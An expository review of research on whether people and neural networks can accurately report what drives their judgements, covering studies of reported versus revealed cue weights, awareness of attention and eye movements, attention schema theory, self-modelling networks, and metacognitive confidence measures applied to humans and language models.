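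That source may have been long-standing self-knowledge, such as knowing that one dislikes traffic noise, rather than access to the weighing process. Morris and colleagues checked for this and found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers were no better at judging people demographically similar to themselves. These results count against the idea that participants relied on theories learned through practice or shared with similar people, but neither check would detect a purely personal dislike of traffic. To learn whether a cue counted for or against an option, the researchers also asked which of two otherwise equal options the participant would have preferred, a question that participants could answer from their present tastes.

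Morris and colleagues suggest a stricter test in which researchers shift people's choices with subtle visual prompts whose effects would be hard to predict, then see whether people can report the shift. The random weights that researchers have trained into language models serve the same purpose.

### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a gloomier conclusion with a similar task. Their participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools that differed on seven cues, such as graduation rate and average test score. Participants then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each cue. Cash and Oppenheimer call this general approach the knowledge of weights paradigm in another 2024 paper.

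The researchers estimated how much each person valued every level of every cue. A cue's revealed weight was the gap in value between its best and worst levels, as a percentage of the sum of the gaps for all seven cues. If moving from the worst to the best graduation rate adds 3 units of value, and the seven gaps add up to 12, graduation rate has a weight of 25 per cent.

In the first study, which included both parents and other adults, the average correlation between reported and revealed weights was 0.52. It was 0.54 in a sample of only parents with children of high-school age, and 0.48 when the researchers replaced four of the cues with others such as the crime rate. In the last study, most participants also saw an overall grade for each school, from A+ to F, but this did not make their reports more accurate. They also understated their use of the grade, which had an average revealed weight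 of 12 to 17 per cent, depending on the version of the study, but an average reported weight of 6 to 12 per cent.

Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of a parent's weights, so even a parent with perfect self-knowledge would not reach a correlation of 1. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents who chose exactly according to the weights that real participants had reported. The correlations for these simulated parents were between 0.69 and 0.79, well above the human results. This benchmark is probably too demanding, because the simulated parents always chose the school with the highest total. Real people are inconsistent, so some of the gap may reflect careless choices rather than poor self-knowledge.

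The correlations of 0.80 for homes and 0.52 for schools measure different things, so they don't show that people know their taste in homes much better than their taste in schools. Morris and colleagues compare the cues within each person. With that method, if all parents cared most about graduation rates and said so, this shared knowledge would raise everyone's score. Cash and Oppenheimer take one cue at a time and compare people, which tests whether parents who report an unusually high weight on graduation rates really do weigh them more than other parents. General knowledge of what parents want doesn't help with that. A correlation of about 0.5 is therefore evidence that people know something about themselves in particular, though they could have learned it from their own choices, and the study had no observers to test this.

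The errors had a moderate practical effect. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated which school each person would choose under the reported weights and under the revealed ones, and the two differed in 16 to 21 per cent of choices. They conclude that policies which rely on parents to pick the right school should not assume that parents know what drives their decisions. But the choices were hypothetical, and parents who visit real schools might think harder or face more confusing information.

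### When people can say what they did

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave their fullest account of when to trust what people say about their thinking in *Protocol Analysis* (1984). They argued that people can accurately report information they are attending to during a task, because it is in short-term memory and they can put it straight into words. For example, someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud can give the intermediate results. People can often recall such information shortly afterwards. Reports become unreliable when too much time has passed, or when people are asked about something they never attended to or for a general explanation they never formed. People tend to answer such questions anyway, by inference. Practice can make reports less complete, because skilled people no longer attend to every step.

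On Ericsson and Simon's account, the participants that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977 had little chance of answering correctly. The shoppers were examining stockings and had no reason to think about position. The participants who chose homes had the cues in front of them in a table, time to read them, and an instruction to notice how they were choosing, so the account predicts that their reports would be fairly accurate. The recent findings therefore do not contradict the older ones.

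The account also fits a second study by Harries and colleagues, in which 30 general practitioners selected the information they wanted before deciding whether to prescribe. Their ratings of each cue's influence resembled the pattern of what they had looked up, but not the revealed weights. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have known how much attention they had paid to each cue. A doctor who always checks a patient's age, but almost never changes a prescription because of it, would then report that age was important. This could explain why judges so often overstate the influence of minor cues.

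People may also report their weights more accurately when asked soon after each judgement. In a 2006 study described by Newell and Shanks, Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to predict an outcome from several cues and asked after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings correlated strongly with the weights inferred from their predictions. In a 2003 study by Evans and colleagues, people learned which tests predicted a job candidate's suitability, but rated the tests only after 40 further judgements without feedback. In one of the experiments, their ratings distinguished relevant from irrelevant tests in only one of three tasks. The delay may explain this, though Newell and Shanks also suspect that people confused the tasks, which used the same labels for different tests.

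It is still a little surprising that the people choosing homes reported their weights accurately, because nobody has a weight of 0.3 in mind while comparing two homes. A weight summarises 100 choices, and asking for one is the sort of general question that Ericsson and Simon distrusted. Perhaps people noticed that the same consideration kept deciding their choices, and estimated its weight from that. They would still be inferring the weights, but with an advantage over observers, who cannot see anyone else's thoughts.

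None of this is very reassuring about a prejudiced loan officer. He may read the applicant's religion on the form but not think of it as a reason for his decision, or not want to admit that it was one. Choosing between two kitchens gives people no motive to overlook or hide their reasons, but Morris and colleagues accept that people may have motives to remain ignorant of their social biases or to hide them.

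### Learning to report better

If people can report what they attend to, they might be able to report more by attending to their own thinking. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) develops this idea from research on inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because they are attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people counting basketball passes in a film often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking among the players. Morris argues that people plausibly miss many of their own mental events in the same way. If so, they could become aware of these events by attending to them, which would be impossible if the structure of the mind kept the events unconscious.

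Morris calls this idea a largely untested assumption behind therapy and mindfulness practices, and describes the existing evidence as indirect. The home and film studies support it slightly, because people doing the same task varied so much in accuracy. One would expect less variation if a process were simply open or closed to introspection. But differences in effort or measurement error could also explain the variation, and a standard test of attention did not predict who would be accurate. Everyone in these studies was told to notice how they were choosing, so we can't tell whether the instruction helped.

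Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that guides people to attend to their thinking while they choose. If this made their reports more accurate, it would be hard to explain the improvement by better theories about themselves or better inferences from their choices. Paying people for accuracy is less promising. Cash and Oppenheimer cite research in which incentives often failed to improve people's judgements of their own thinking unless combined with something else, such as feedback.

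If people report their weights more accurately after training, the training may have changed their choices instead of their reports. Someone who is watching himself choose may settle on a simple rule that is easy to report, such as always taking the larger home. Researchers could check for this by comparing the revealed weights of trained and untrained people. Accurate reports after feedback are also hard to interpret, because people who have seen their own revealed weights may only be repeating what the researcher told them.

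## What people know about their own attention, and networks that model theirs

Ericsson and Simon thought that people can report what they attend to and have to guess about the rest. If so, the accuracy of a report depends on how people come to attend to some cues and not others, and on whether they know which cues they attended to.

### Learning which features matter

A first-time renter doesn't know which features of a flat will matter after six months there, and learning about every combination of features separately would take far too long. *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* (Niv, Daniel and colleagues, 2015) proposes that people simplify such problems by learning which few dimensions predict reward. Its results suggest that brain areas that control attention help select those dimensions.

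In *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) measured attention while people learned. Their 25 participants lay in a brain scanner and repeatedly chose one of three pictures, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. In each game of 25 choices, only one of these categories affected the chance of a reward. If it was tools, for example, the picture with the wrench might bring a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other two 25 per cent. Participants had to discover the rule by trial and error, and it changed with each game. They mastered about 11 of the 25 games.

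The researchers measured attention by how long each participant looked at each dimension and by how strongly the participant's brain activity resembled the activity typical of seeing faces, landmarks or tools. The two measures correlated at only 0.34, so each may capture something the other misses. The researchers combined them into three attention weights for every choice and used these in a model of learning.

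In the model, each feature has a learned value. The value *V* of a picture is the sum of its three feature values, each multiplied by the attention weight for that dimension. After the participant sees the reward *r*, each feature of the chosen picture changes in value by

η × attention weight × (*r* − *V*)

where η is the participant's learning rate. Suppose a participant gives 60 per cent of her attention to the tool and 20 per cent each to the face and the landmark, and their values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. The picture is then worth 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.46. If she chooses it and gets a reward of 1, the difference is 0.54. With a learning rate of 0.5, the tool gains 0.16 in value but the face only 0.05. Attention has made the tool count for more in her choice, and she has also learned more about it.

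Leong and colleagues compared this model with versions in which attention affected only the choice, only the learning, or neither. They tested each version on games not used to fit it, and the full model made the best predictions for 21 of the 25 participants. What participants had learned also influenced their attention. The dimension they attended to most contained the highest-valued feature on 61 per cent of trials, rising to 72 per cent when attention was most concentrated. Participants were more likely to switch to another dimension after several unrewarded choices.

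The researchers measured attention without controlling it, so the results don't establish that attention caused the choices. Someone who suspects that tools matter will both look at tools and base their choices on them. Leong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives better evidence of a causal effect. In that experiment, drawing people's attention to the healthiness of foods made them more likely to choose healthy ones.

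Even if attention affects choices, an attention weight is not the same as a revealed weight. If all three faces have the same learned value, attention to faces adds the same amount to every picture and can't change which one a person chooses. People may also look at a feature because they are unsure about it. In Pearce and Hall's 1980 theory, people attend to the features they know least about, whereas in an older theory by Mackintosh they attend to the features that best predict reward. Leong and colleagues got slightly better predictions when they measured attention separately during the choice and during the outcome, so attention may serve a different purpose at each stage. Someone could therefore report her attention accurately and still misjudge her revealed weights. This may have happened to the doctors who overrated the influence of information they had looked up.

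### Where people think they looked

Earlier studies of this kind of learning inferred attention from people's choices or self-reports. Self-reports are useful only if people know what they attended to, which researchers can check with eye trackers.

In *You think you know where you looked?*, Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) had people search for objects or changes in natural and artificial scenes, then click where they thought they had looked. The participants were not significantly better at this than at guessing where somebody else might have looked. In a similar task in *Even if I showed you where you looked*, seventeen people searched "Where's Waldo" pictures for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places. Their clicks had a 26 per cent overlap with the places where they had actually looked, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance and a best possible score of 66 per cent. The overlap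 rose to only 28 per cent on trials where a spotlight on the screen had followed their gaze.

Clarke, Mahon and colleagues (2017), in *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*, tried three other methods. In one experiment, people searched crowded cartoon scenes for a particular figure. Later they saw each scene again with two lines drawn over it, one tracing their own gaze and the other another person's. When both people had searched for the same figure, participants did no better than chance at picking out their own line. They were right 64 to 77 per cent of the time when the other person had searched for something else, probably because they remembered their target and could see which line led to it.

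In another experiment, people viewed a photograph for three seconds, named about five objects from memory, and then said whether they had looked directly at a particular object. Their answers depended more on whether they had named the object than on whether they had looked at it. A statistical model of the answers gave these probabilities of a "yes":

| What the person had done | Probability of claiming to have looked |
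|---|---|
| Neither looked at the object nor named it | 14% |
| Looked at it but not named it | 33% |
| Named it but not looked at it | 63% |

People seem to have reasoned that if they remembered an object, they must have looked at it. This is a sensible guess, because people tend to remember what they look at. But anyone who heard the list of named objects could have made the same guess, and the median participant was only 3.8 percentage points more accurate than that guess. These people therefore had very little privileged access to where they had looked.

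In the last experiment, people had to remember only the eye movement they had just made, not a complicated scene. They moved their eyes to a cross, which sometimes jumped during the movement, so they had to correct their aim. Half a second later, they watched an animated replay of either that movement or someone else's. They could not tell which it was, even when the movement included a large correction.

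People notice some of their own eye movements. In *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness* (Mahon, Clarke and Hunt, 2018), sudden distractors drew people's gaze away from a target, and people reported about a quarter of these errors. The paper cites an earlier study in which people reported nearly two thirds, perhaps because the distractors were further from the target and the errors more obvious. Awareness was low again in the more recent *In pursuit of saccade awareness*, which tested the small jumps that eyes make to catch up with a moving object.

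These findings are compatible with the accurate reports from people choosing homes. Someone can know that she was comparing kitchens without remembering the sequence of her glances. People can also attend to things without looking directly at them. Mahon and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice an error when their eyes had rested longer on the distractor, but not when the distractor had received more attention by a separate measure. The photograph experiment suggests one way reports of weights could go wrong, though nobody has shown that this happens. A person who easily remembers a cue may infer that it influenced her, just as people inferred that they had looked at the objects they remembered.

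### Objects people say they did not notice

In inattentional blindness, people may instead know more than they report. Researchers usually ask people whether they noticed anything unusual and take "no" to mean they saw nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in five experiments with about 25,000 people.

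In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the final trial a red line appeared beside the cross. About 29 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told the participants about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 64 per cent chose the correct side, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

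The effect weakened but persisted when the object stayed in view for longer. In the last experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often some squares bounced off the edges. Those who denied noticing the shape did slightly better than chance at naming its colour and shape, but not at saying which side it had been on. About 7 per cent of people who were shown no extra shape said they had noticed something, while about 29 per cent of those who were shown one said they hadn't. This suggests people are cautious about saying yes, perhaps because they doubt that what they glimpsed counts as unusual.

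These results describe groups, so they don't show that everyone who denied noticing the line had some information about it. The deniers in the first experiment would also have scored about 64 per cent if 27 per cent of them had known the line's side for certain and the rest had guessed. Still, a loan officer's sincere claim that he never noticed the applicant's religion is weak evidence that it had no effect on him. Nartker and colleagues did not test whether the unnoticed objects influenced any judgement, so it would take a counterfactual test to find out whether the religion affected his decision.

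People's confidence can also reflect knowledge that they don't put into words. Rachel Denison and colleagues found in 2018 that people adjust their confidence according to where they directed their attention. This adjustment is imperfect. Zizlsperger, Sauvigny and Haarmeier (2012), in *Selective Attention Increases Choice Certainty in Human Decision Making*, found that attention increased people's certainty about moving patterns more than it increased their accuracy. In *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* (Recht, Mamassian and de Gardelle, 2019), people picked out two letters from a rapid stream. When both letters fell within the same brief spell of attention, people were underconfident about the second.

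People's general beliefs about attention are unreliable too. According to *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic*, people think they can split their attention between places, and that it covers a larger area than laboratory studies have found. In *Change blindness blindness*, participants expected to detect as many changes in a scene when they weren't looking for them as when they were, but they missed more.

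### Attention schema theory

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's *attention schema theory* would make such errors unsurprising. It holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control attention. *Illusionism Big and Small* compares this attention schema to the body schema, the brain's model of the body. To reach for a cup, the brain needs to track roughly where the arm is and how it moves, but not every muscle fibre. A rough model of attention might likewise be enough to direct it. On this theory, people who say they are aware of an apple are drawing on the schema, not on the detailed process by which the brain selected the apple. Their report can therefore be sincere and roughly right about what they are attending to, but describe poorly how attention works.

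*The attention schema theory* argues that the brain almost certainly has such a schema, because it has to control attention, which is complex and variable, and efficient control requires an internal model. A model of attention would also have other uses. Someone on a diet who understands that he tends to want what he attends to can stay away from the dessert table, and someone on safari who can tell that a lion is paying close attention to her can get back in the car.

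The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the brain controlling attention to the brain having a model of attention. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of itself, and a brain could perhaps direct attention with a set of learned responses. Supporters can answer that attention is much harder to control than a radiator, but how much of a model that control requires is then an empirical question.

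*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) cites work in which disrupting people's model of their attention affected their voluntary control of it. Researchers cannot observe this model directly, so they have to infer that they disrupted it and not something else. Nartker and colleagues mention that inattentional blindness is also used to support the theory, because it seems to show that people are unaware of things they don't attend to. This support is weaker if people who deny noticing an object are often partly aware of it.

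Research on eye movements creates a problem for the claim that reports draw on the schema. Clarke and colleagues point out that people can hardly report their past eye movements, even though the brain clearly uses information about them in searching, correcting errors and learning. An attention schema could likewise help control attention without being available to speech. Graziano could reply that eye movements are not the same as attention, and that a simplified model would leave out such details anyway. That is reasonable, but if the theory is compatible with both good and bad reports, we can't use it to predict which ones to trust until someone works out what the schema contains.

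### Agents with a model of their attention

Researchers can build a schema into an artificial network instead of inferring that one exists. Wilterson and Graziano did this in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2021). They trained an agent, by rewarding its successes, to track a ball in a noisy environment and catch it with a paddle. The agent had a movable spotlight of attention, and some versions also had an attention schema, which encoded the spotlight's location and extent. Only these versions learned to control the spotlight.

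This clearly shows that a schema can help, but Wilterson and Graziano built the correct information into theirs. Without the schema, an agent with no other way to track its spotlight would naturally have trouble steering it. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* therefore examined whether an agent can learn a schema for itself. It found that a schema emerged when the agent needed one to control its attention, and that this schema contained hints about the state of attention. This supports a more limited claim than Graziano's argument about brains, since whether a schema is necessary seems to depend on the agent and its environment.

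*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023) compares five ways of connecting an attention mechanism to the network that controls it. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, summarise its results as showing that an attention schema helped an agent modestly when it worked alone, but greatly when it had to cooperate with others. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that this is because an agent that has learned to predict its own attention can reuse some of that learning to predict the attention of others. A schema also makes the network more complex, which could itself improve performance, so the paper includes an experiment to test this alternative.

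Better steering and cooperation are evidence that a schema carries useful information about attention, but not that an agent could answer a question about its attention. An agent that catches more balls may use the position of its spotlight at every step without having any output that states the position.

### Predicting one's own activations

Premakumar and colleagues worked with simpler networks that had no attention schema. They trained these networks to recognise handwritten digits, to classify small colour photographs, or to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. As a second task, each network had to predict some of its own activations. Its final layer produced both the classification and a list of predicted activations, and training tried to minimise the loss

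*L* = *uC* + (*w*/*n*) Σ(*â* − *a*)²

Here *C* is the classification loss, *a* is an actual activation and *â* is the network's prediction of it. The sum covers all *n* activations the network predicts, and *u* and *w* set the relative importance of the two tasks.

Training can reduce the second term by changing either the predictions or the activations, because both depend on the network's parameters. If an activation is 2.0 and the prediction is 1.5, the squared error is 0.25, and training can reduce it by raising the prediction or lowering the activation. Premakumar and colleagues expected training on this term to make the networks simpler, since simple activations are easier to predict.

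They measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread of the parameters in the final layer, where many values close to zero mean that some of the network's inputs have almost no effect. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which they interpret as the model's effective number of dimensions. They removed the self-prediction outputs before taking either measurement, so that the networks they compared had the same structure. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

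| Task | Weight *w* on self-prediction | Effect on complexity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 to 50 | Lower on both measures, except in some small networks at weights of 20 and 50 | Small, except in the same small networks, which failed to learn the task properly |
| Colour photographs | 0.5 to 2 | Lower on both measures | No improvement |
| Film reviews | 100 or 500 | Lower on both measures | Slight improvement |

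Giving more weight to self-prediction usually lowered complexity further. The main finding is fairly convincing for small classifiers because it held across three tasks, but these classifiers are far simpler than language models.

It is less clear how much the networks learned about themselves. In the digit and review networks, the layer whose activations had to be predicted feeds directly into the final layer. A network could therefore do the second task perfectly by copying those activations to its outputs, without having what we would normally call a model of itself. Premakumar and colleagues don't give a figure for how accurate the predictions were, so the gain in simplicity could have come with good or only moderate self-prediction.

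Self-prediction also changes the process the network is predicting, much as training people to report their weights may change how they choose. This would be useful for some purposes, because a simpler judge is easier to understand. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that networks trained this way should be easier for other agents to predict, though they did not test it. If they are right, the training might not increase the network's privileged access, because an outside observer would also get better at predicting it.

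### From a self-model to a report

Suppose a network chooses between flats by their size, light and noise, and also predicts its own activations. It has outputs for its choice and for the predicted activations, but none for reporting which cue mattered most. Adding the ability to produce words would not be enough, because the activations are not labelled with the cues that produced them.

Even a perfect prediction of an activation may not show what caused it. Suppose an activation equals 0.8 times the difference in size plus 0.3 times the difference in light. A flat that is three units larger and equally light produces an activation of 2.4, and so does a flat of equal size that is eight units lighter. A network that predicts 2.4 is right both times, but the prediction doesn't show whether size or light was responsible. The rest of the network may contain enough information to tell the two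 cases apart, but the loss function doesn't reward the network for using it that way.

An attention schema comes closer to an answer, because it represents which parts of the input the network is selecting. It could in principle support a report such as "I attended mostly to noise". But if both flats are equally noisy, noise made no difference to the choice, however much attention it received. Attention weights have the same limitation when researchers use them to explain a network's output. To report which cue mattered, the network would also need to represent how its judgement depends on that cue.

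Researchers could train a network to report how much weight it gives each cue by adding one output per cue and rewarding accurate reports. The network might then report all three weights accurately, but only because it has stored three numbers unconnected to how it chooses. To check, researchers could alter its parameters so that noise counts twice as much in its choices, then see whether the reported weight changes without further training. If it doesn't, the report was accurate before the change but was not grounded in how the network chooses.

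## What confidence reveals about a judgement and what it leaves out

A judge who can't say which cue decided a case may still be able to say how likely the decision is to be right. Such confidence reports are easier to check than reported weights, because anyone with the right answers can count how often the judge is right when she says she is 80 per cent sure. Psychologists treat these reports as a form of *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and have developed ways to score them that researchers now apply to language models.

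### Counting confident answers

Suppose someone answers 200 quiz questions and marks each answer as high or low confidence before learning the result. Half of her answers are right.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 80 | 40 |
| Low confidence | 20 | 60 |

She was confident in 80 per cent of her right answers and 40 per cent of her wrong ones. The review *How to measure metacognition* calls these the type 2 hit rate and the type 2 false-alarm rate, where "type 2" means a judgement about one's own answer. The gap between them reflects her *metacognitive sensitivity*, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, she is more confident in the right one 48 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6), and the two tie 44 per cent of the time. Counting each tie as half gives 0.70, on a scale where 0.5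 is chance and 1 is perfect. This number is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, or AUC.

*Calibration* is a separate matter. A judge is well calibrated if she is right 80 per cent of the time when she says she is 80 per cent sure. If the quiz-taker means "90 per cent sure" by high confidence, she is overconfident, because only 80 of her 120 confident answers (67 per cent) were right.

Being well calibrated is a separate ability from being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and someone can have either without the other. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a judge who is always 100 per cent sure when right and 99 per cent sure when wrong. Her confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but she is far too confident in the wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives the opposite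 example of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

### Correcting for an easy task

Sensitivity also depends on the task, and the same person will usually seem to have more of it when the task is easy. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception, offers a way to correct for this. Suppose someone sees a striped pattern and has to say whether it leans left or right. The theory assumes that each pattern produces an internal signal, a single number that varies because perception is noisy. Signals from left-leaning patterns form a bell curve around one average, and signals from right-leaning patterns form a bell curve around a higher one, both with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "right" whenever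 the signal exceeds some threshold. The distance between the two averages is called *d′*, and researchers calculate it as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of right-leaning patterns that she calls "right", *F* is the share of left-leaning patterns that she calls "right", and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If *H* is 0.83 and *F* is 0.17, *d′* is 0.95 + 0.95, or 1.9.

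An ideal judge would base her confidence on the same signal as her answer and be more confident the further that signal was from the threshold. Her *d′* would then limit how well her confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who sees nothing and guesses has a *d′* of zero, and her confidence can't separate them at all because she is right only by chance.

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduced *meta-d′*, the *d′* that an ideal judge would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. Dividing *meta-d′* by the person's real *d′* shows how much of the available evidence she used in rating her confidence.

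Suppose a person judging the striped patterns is confident about 80 per cent of her right answers and 40 per cent of her wrong ones, like the quiz-taker. An ideal judge who favours neither answer would need a *d′* of about 1.9 to produce those rates, so her meta-*d′* is about 1.9. If 83 per cent of her answers are right, her *d′* is also 1.9 and the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* is 1. If 91 per cent are right, her *d′* is about 2.7 and the ratio is 0.7. Her confidence is equally informative in both cases, but in the second she had better evidence and didn't use about 30 per cent of it in her ratings.

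*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examines 17 measures and finds that the traditional ones depend strongly on task performance, while the ratio depends on it only weakly. But according to *Measuring metacognitive performance*, the same person can get quite different ratios from one test to the next unless the tests are longer than usual. A low ratio also doesn't show what caused it, since someone who uses the confidence scale inconsistently will score as badly as someone whose confidence draws on noisier evidence.

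### How people detect their own errors

People sometimes know they have made a mistake as soon as they make it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of confidence and ask which allow for this. Suppose someone has to say whether dots are drifting left or right. Her signal averages −1 for left and +1 for right, with a standard deviation of 1, and she answers "right" if it is above zero.

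In the first-order model, the same signal determines both the choice and the confidence. If an observer judging whether dots are drifting left or right receives a signal of 0.5, she answers "right" with a confidence of 73 per cent, which is the probability that the dots are drifting right given that signal. A signal that favoured "left" would have made her answer "left", so her confidence can never fall below 50 per cent. This means the model can't represent an observer who believes she has just made a mistake, only one who is unsure.

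In the postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice. If her first signal is 0.5 and the next is −1.2, the total of −0.7 favours "left". Her confidence in "right" drops to 20 per cent, so she realises she was probably wrong.

In the second-order model, a person who answers "right" rather than "left" has no direct access to the signal behind her choice. Her confidence comes from combining a separate noisy signal, correlated with the first, with the answer she gave and her beliefs about how reliable both signals are. Fleming and Daw point out that she would use the same calculation to judge somebody else's answer. In one of their simulations, the separate signal is zero, which favours neither direction, but her confidence is still about 70 per cent because her choices are usually correct. If the separate signal points strongly left, her confidence falls below 50 per cent and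 she detects an error.

Either late evidence or a separate signal can therefore explain error detection, but a single shared signal cannot. Both explanations have some support. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* reports brain recordings in which evidence continued to build up after people had chosen, even when there was nothing more to see. But scalp electrodes also pick up a response to errors at about the moment people make them. Fleming and Daw suggest that detection this fast may require evidence against the choice to build up in parallel.

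The second-order model also makes its own prediction that if people use their choice as evidence, they should judge their accuracy better after choosing than before, and their confidence should be lower overall. Fleming and Daw found a published experiment on anagrams in which people did judge their accuracy better when they chose first. Their confidence was also lower, but not significantly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes two later experiments in which people's ratings were more efficient when they had information about their own response, though confidence fell in only one of them. Fleming and Daw don't claim that all confidence works this way.

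Confidence may be partly an inference from one's own behaviour, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought explanations were. But the person also has a signal that an observer lacks, so she can have privileged access to how likely she is to be right without access to the evidence behind her choice. This signal can even be better than the one that drove the choice, which would explain why meta-*d′* sometimes exceeds *d′*. In that case she knows more about whether she was right than her choices show, but she may still not know what misled her when she was wrong.

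### Evidence for and against the chosen answer

The same evidence may also carry a different weight in a person's confidence than it did in their choice. Suppose a blurred picture contains some evidence of a face and some evidence of a house. If someone has to choose between the two, both the choice and the confidence in it should depend only on the difference in evidence. Many studies have found instead that confidence depends mainly on the evidence for the chosen option and largely ignores the evidence against it, which psychologists call the *positive evidence bias*. As a result, adding equal evidence to both sides can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

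*How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (Boldt, Sun and Desender, 2025) describes a study in which Peters and colleagues recorded brain activity with electrodes inside the skull while people classified pictures as faces or houses. Activity related to both options predicted people's choices, but only activity related to the chosen option was associated with their confidence. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* discusses a 2016 experiment designed to produce an odd consequence of this bias towards the chosen option. As people got better at the task, their confidence distinguished less well between correct and incorrect responses for one of the two answers.

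The bias may be a reasonable response to a complicated world, though many psychologists regard it as a flaw in metacognition. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to classify images and to predict whether their own classifications were correct. The networks developed the same bias, which *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* attributes to the statistics of natural input.

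Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, give a simpler explanation, that people consider more possibilities than the experimenter offers. Suppose the evidence for a face has a strength of 2 and the evidence for a house has a strength of 1. For an ideal judge who considers only these two, in the simplest version of their model, the probability of a face is

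*e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹) = 0.73

The probability of a face is still 0.73 if both strengths rise by 1. Suppose she also considers eight other things the picture might show, each with a strength of 0. These add 8 to the bottom of the fraction, and the probability falls to 0.41. If the strengths for the face and the house then both rise by 1, the probability increases to 0.57. She is no better at choosing between a face and a house, but she has good reason to be surer, because the picture is now less likely to show something else. An experimenter who knows that the picture can only show a face or a house would see her added confidence as a bias.

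Researchers also dispute how strong the evidence for the bias is. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* points out that models with the bias usually do poorly against a wider range of models, such as those in which confidence is noisy or rises when the picture is easier to see. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* questions the claim that choices, unlike confidence, weigh both sides equally. Someone who ignored houses and answered "face" only when she saw enough evidence of one would still seem to use both kinds of evidence, because whenever she answered "house", the evidence of a face would count as evidence against her choice.

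Boldt and colleagues found the opposite bias when they reanalysed nine datasets in which a total of 176 people saw eight coloured shapes and judged whether the average colour was red or blue. People's confidence relied too much on the shapes that conflicted with their answer. They think this is because people are most sensitive to colours near the boundary between red and blue. In a mostly red display, the bluer shapes are closest to that boundary. They tested this by showing 32 people identical purple displays and asking them to distinguish purple from blue in some blocks and from red in others. As they predicted, moving the boundary changed how the shapes affected confidence. They suggest that the usual bias appears when the two options have separate evidence, as faces and houses do, and the opposite bias when the evidence lies on a single scale.

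Whichever account is right, researchers can't assume that a cue has the same weight in confidence as in the choice. A loan officer's confidence in her refusals may depend mostly on the applicants' debts, even if the refusals depended equally on their debts and incomes.

### Confidence in language models

The two main ways to measure a language model's confidence are to ask the model how sure it is and to look at the probability it assigns to its answer. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to option A on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in A is 0.7 by the second method. For open-ended questions, a researcher can ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability it assigns to "true".

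Kadavath and colleagues used the last of these methods in 2022. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they also found that models gave well-calibrated scores on various kinds of multiple-choice questions. Later work found that models are mostly overconfident when asked to state their confidence in words. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews studies in which answer probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. One reason may be that models use confidence scales crudely. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78 per cent of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

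Only stated confidence is a report by the model. An answer probability is a researcher's measurement of the model's output, and Steyvers and Peters compare taking this measurement to inferring a rat's confidence from how long it waits for food. If the probability separates right from wrong answers, the network has some information about its accuracy but may not be able to put it into words. Cacioli also describes the probability of a written answer as a measure of fluency, which reflects more than whether the answer is correct.

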